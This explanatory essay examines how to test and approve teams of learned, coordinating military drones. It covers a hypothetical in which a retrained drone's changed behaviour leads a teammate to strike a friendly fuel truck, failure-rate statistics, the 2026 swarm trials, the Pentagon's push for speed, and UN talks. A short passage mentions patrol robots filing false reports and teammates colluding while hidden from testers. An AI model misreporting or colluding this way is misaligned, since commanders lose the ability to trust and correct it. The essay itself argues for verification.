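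### A retrained drone joins the team

Suppose four armed drones have learned together in a simulator to hunt mobile rocket launchers. One drone keeps attacking a new kind of decoy, so its developer retrains it alone. In solo tests, the retrained drone ignores the decoys and finds more launchers.

The old drone D always climbed before it attacked, and the other drones had learned to treat the climb as a sign that the target was taken. The new D attacks without climbing, so drone B heads for a launcher that D has just destroyed. B finds only smoke and attacks the nearest similar-looking vehicle, a friendly fuel truck.

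This is an unintended engagement by a drone that nobody changed. Under the directive, D clearly needs retesting. But if officials treat each drone as a separate weapon system, testers could retest D, find that it has improved, and return it to the team without testing B. Treating the whole team as the system that changed would better serve the rule's purpose.

*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes a related change, which is to define an autonomous weapon as including the software that assigns targets and directs the force, as well as the drone or munition that carries out the attack. This would help when one program gives the orders, but the four drones have no such program. Each has learned its own part of dividing up the targets, so the definition would have to cover their policies together.

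A soldier authorising each strike might have saved the truck, but would have had the same problems as the Patriot crews if the only evidence was B's own label on the target. Requiring authorisation could also change which rules apply, because drones that can't attack without it don't meet the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon. They would still have to satisfy the requirements for semi-autonomous weapons, but might not need the senior review.

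ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September 2026 Pentagon memorandum on counter-drone systems. It bars the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. That is sensible for identical equipment. If the Pentagon applied the same rule to the drone team, the team would be reviewed again only if someone recognised D's retraining as a new risk, and D's better solo scores would make people less likely to recognise it.

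### Why 3,000 missions aren't enough

Suppose a team has a probability p of failing on any mission, and the missions are independent. The chance of completing n missions without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a team fails on 0.1% of missions, the chance that it completes 3,000 missions without a failure is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or just under 5%. After 3,000 missions without a failure, testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. If the team fails once, they need about 4,740 missions in total to support the same claim. When there are no failures in n missions, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n.

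A failure rate of 0.1% per mission may be too high. At that rate, a team that flies 20 missions a day would have a 45% chance of at least one failure in a 30-day month. In 2003, Patriot units fired on friendly aircraft about once per 20,500 coalition sorties. To show with about 95% confidence that a new system does better, testers would need about 61,000 sorties in which it never fired on a friendly aircraft.

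The missions also have to be independent of one another and resemble real use. Some StarCraft teams won by following a memorised timetable of actions, so running the same battle 3,000 times with such a team would reveal little more than running it once.

Even a good result applies only to the conditions tested. Suppose a unit has ten different policies and can put any four in a team. That gives

10! / (4! × 6!) = 210 teams

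If the teams may have to work in five kinds of terrain and four communication states (say, a full link, a delayed link, an intermittent link and none), there are 210 × 5 × 4 = 4,200 conditions. At 3,000 missions each, testers need 12.6 million missions. If each mission takes half an hour and one team flies at a time, the testing would take about 720 years of continuous flying.

The count of 210 possible teams is a fairly low estimate of what testers would have to cover, because it assumes that it doesn't matter which drone takes which place in the team. If the four places are different jobs, there are 5,040 possible teams. The count also leaves out weather, changes in enemy tactics, and the soldiers on the ground.

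Each policy belongs to 84 of the 210 teams, so replacing one policy with a retrained version creates 1,680 untested conditions each time. Testing them all to the same standard takes another 5.04 million missions.

### How to test less

Testers can sample unevenly, running more missions in the conditions where a failure seems most likely or would do the most harm. Giving the 400 riskiest conditions 3,000 missions each and the other 3,800 only 300 each would take about 2.3 million missions. In each of the less tested conditions, 300 missions without a failure would show only that the failure rate is below about 1%. The method also assumes that testers can tell in advance which conditions are risky. In the four-drone example, they would have to suspect that D's climb mattered to B.

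Testers can also choose teams so that every policy is tested with every other. If they divide the ten policies into five couples and test every combination of two couples, they need only ten teams. Across all the terrains and communication states, that takes 600,000 missions. Replacing one policy then affects four of the ten teams, so retesting takes 240,000 missions instead of 5.04 million. This would probably catch the failure between B and D. But it could miss a failure that appears only when three particular policies are in the same team, and it assumes that two policies that work badly together will do so whoever their teammates are.

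A much smaller test would draw 3,000 missions at random from all 4,200 conditions. If none failed, the *average* failure rate would probably be below 0.1%. But about half the conditions would never come up, and a condition in which the team failed every time would raise the average by only 0.024 percentage points. A commander can use random sampling to estimate how often the teams will fail overall, but it is a poor way to find the one combination in which the team always attacks fuel trucks.

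A thousand copies of a simulator, each running 100 times faster than real time, could get through all 12.6 million half-hour missions in 63 hours. But the results would carry over to the battlefield only if the simulator reproduced whatever would cause a real failure. For example, the Army's StarCraft commander drove through supposedly impassable terrain, and more battles in the same simulator would not have shown that the route was impassable in reality.

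Simulation is more trustworthy for finding dangerous cases, which testers can then try with real drones. These flights can also show where the simulator is wrong. The flights alone can't measure a low failure rate, because 30 flights without a failure only rule out a rate above about 10%.

The Pentagon could limit approval to three fixed teams, two kinds of terrain and two communication states. That leaves 12 conditions to test, or 36,000 missions. This approach is consistent with the directive, which already limits weapons to a geographic area.

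Software can enforce some limits, such as keeping a drone inside a boundary, but it can't stop an enemy from jamming the radio or shooting down a teammate. Developers could program the drones to return to base if either happens, and then test that response, but a soldier who was relying on the drones would be left without them, perhaps when he needed them most. In wartime, a commander who has lost a drone from each of two approved teams would also be tempted to combine the survivors.

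All these calculations assume that testers recognise failures. Testers who only counted the streets reported clear, for example, would miss the patrol robots' false reports. The Army's false-position test and a regret-based audit could help them look for hidden dependence or collusion between teammates.

### What the 2026 trials tested

The British Army's swarm trial used a test bed of eight real uncrewed aircraft that Dstl, the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, developed with industry. Applied Intuition and BlueBear, a Saab company, each led an industry group that supplied a competing version. The Army has completed eight weeks of experiments and plans more in 2026 and 2027 to judge how useful swarms are for jobs such as reconnaissance.

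Dstl calls the experiments successful, but its announcement gives no figures, such as how often the swarm finished a task or how well it coped with losing a drone. Dstl describes "collective control" and more than a decade of research on AI and swarming, but doesn't say whether the drones learned to coordinate. The trial wasn't meant to measure a very low failure rate, and it would have needed 54 missions a day to reach 3,000 in eight weeks.

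If the software allows it, Dstl could use the two versions of the swarm to test for brittle teamwork, by putting one of BlueBear's drones into the other group's swarm and measuring how much worse it does. The experiment would also show whether drones can work together under the "open architectures" that Dstl wants, or merely exchange data.

In August 2026, soldiers at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, tested uncrewed systems that could help troops break through obstacles. *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (Oliverio, 2026) describes autonomous trucks, robotic breaching equipment, mine detectors, drone swarms and a counter-drone turret, all used on the same problem. A person had to give authorisation before the turret could use its weapon.

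This field experiment came closer than Dstl's to a mixed human-machine team, because soldiers and different machines had to work on one operation. Soldiers and companies collected feedback, but Oliverio gives no measurements and doesn't say how the machines coordinated. Soldiers planned flight routes for the small Bumblebee drones, so at least some of the coordination came from people. The Army plans to assess a unit with autonomous breaching prototypes in early 2027, and the results could provide firmer evidence if the Army publishes them.

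Mindgame is a tournament of simulated war games in which people play against AI. *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026) reports that military personnel, government civilians and defence contractors could apply to play the online games, which involve drone swarms and carrier strike groups. The tournament is scheduled to run from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027, so there are no results yet.

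The AI comes from a company called Strategy Robot. The Marine Corps says it isn't scripted and uses computational game theory to develop and adapt its plans. That doesn't establish whether it learned its strategy through reinforcement learning, searches for moves during the game, or does both. Either way, the tournament tests one adversary that may command many simulated units, as the Army's StarCraft commander did. It could show whether people can beat the AI, but not whether they could work beside it. (A language model will discuss each game with the players afterwards, but it isn't a teammate during the fight.)

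The public accounts of these three efforts don't show that any of them tested learned coordination between machines, and they give no failure rates. The armed forces may have better data that they haven't released. But a successful swarm demonstration doesn't show that a learned team is ready for combat, because the swarm may not have learned its teamwork and the demonstration may have covered only a few conditions.

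### The argument for moving faster

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026, arguing that war is changing faster than the process that supports it (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*). A November memo sets 1 October 2027 as the target date for initial operational capability (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

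CSIS gives the most detailed argument for speed. In Ukraine, it can take three to six people to carry out a typical strike with one small drone, and most drones become useless when jamming cuts their link to an operator. More autonomous drones would need fewer people and could keep working without the link. CSIS also argues that Russia learns from every engagement, so the United States falls behind while it deliberates.

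The labour and jamming arguments are persuasive. The claim about Russia needs more care because CSIS says in one place that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems and in another that nobody has fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy. Russia could still be learning quickly from partly autonomous drones, but such learning isn't evidence that it has reliable learned teams.

US targeting doctrine is also moving toward greater autonomy. An April 2026 revision states that future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. A Pentagon official replied that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Both statements can be true, since the official described current practice and the doctrine concerns the future.

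Gallego worries that a rushed rewrite of Directive 3000.09 could weaken testing and lead to friendly fire. He adds that an accident on an ally's territory could make the United States lose access to bases there, which would give an enemy a reason to cause one by manipulating a hastily fielded weapon. The political reaction to an attack by a compromised drone might do more damage than the attack itself.

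There is also some evidence that the Pentagon struggles to follow its existing guidance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. The GAO surveyed officials from ten AI projects. Four said their project's requirements didn't align with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

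Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to show how common these problems are, and some were at an early stage. Six of the ten teams had identified operational risks, which is not in itself a bad sign, since a team that found none might not have looked. It is more worrying that in February the division that helps teach staff about the principles had filled only three of its ten authorised posts. Monitoring after deployment matters a good deal because retraining a policy can change how a team behaves without visibly changing the drones.

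The leaders of the effort to create the new command say that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" will decide which systems to expand, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. This is better than approving a system from documents alone. But if a team flies 300 combat missions without hitting its own side, that shows only that it does so on fewer than about 1% of missions, even if all the missions were independent and alike. In combat, it may take days to find out what a drone hit. And if developers update the policies between missions, the earlier results are partly evidence about a different team.

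It also matters who runs the tests. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* lists operational testing, training and deployment as jobs for the same task force. The Senate committee's bill would give a similar new command its own authority over operational tests. This could get lessons from the field to developers quickly, but testers would work for an organisation with a deadline to meet. Outside testers would be a useful check, particularly for team failures that no drone's manufacturer is accountable for.

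Speed and verification conflict less during experiments than at approval, when a commander may want to use a promising team before anyone has tested it with its current members. CSIS wants the military to start experimenting now, on its own training grounds, and to analyse each mission and measure where the systems fail. That would produce the data testers need.

A commander facing an immediate attack might reasonably accept an untested team if the alternative is no defence. But one accident can lead to restrictions that cancel the time saved by skipping tests, like those placed on the Patriot system after it shot down Nathan White's jet.

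### What countries have agreed so far

Governments are discussing autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. According to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?*, they agreed on basic elements of a definition in September 2026, before a review conference scheduled for 16–20 November in Geneva.

They have also agreed by consensus to prepare a new instrument on how international humanitarian law applies to these weapons, as UA.News' *Britain backs UN document on autonomous weapons development* reports. They are to consider whether existing law needs developing and recommend a legal form for the instrument, which could be a binding protocol. The United Kingdom changed its position to join the consensus, having previously considered existing law sufficient. The agreement doesn't yet restrict anyone's weapons.

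The United States and China have a less formal understanding. Sky News Arabia's *تفاهم أميركي صيني.. هل يمنع الآلة من اتخاذ قرار القتل؟* reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI, and that advanced systems would not make independent decisions about major operations. Bessent gave no written text, no definition of a major operation and no way to check compliance.

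The talks concern weapons that are close to use. Outlook India reports that a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, on 6 July 2026. People directed the drone to the station, and a New York Times investigation found that its software then apparently used visual recognition to choose a target, probably the propane tanks. The attack involved a single drone, so it isn't evidence about learned teamwork.

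When machines work as a team, it is harder to say which one selected the target. One drone may find a vehicle, another may classify it as hostile, and a third may fire because of what the other two did. If an international rule covers only the drone that fires, a government could comply by having a person approve that last step, and the rule would not cover the learned decisions that led to it.
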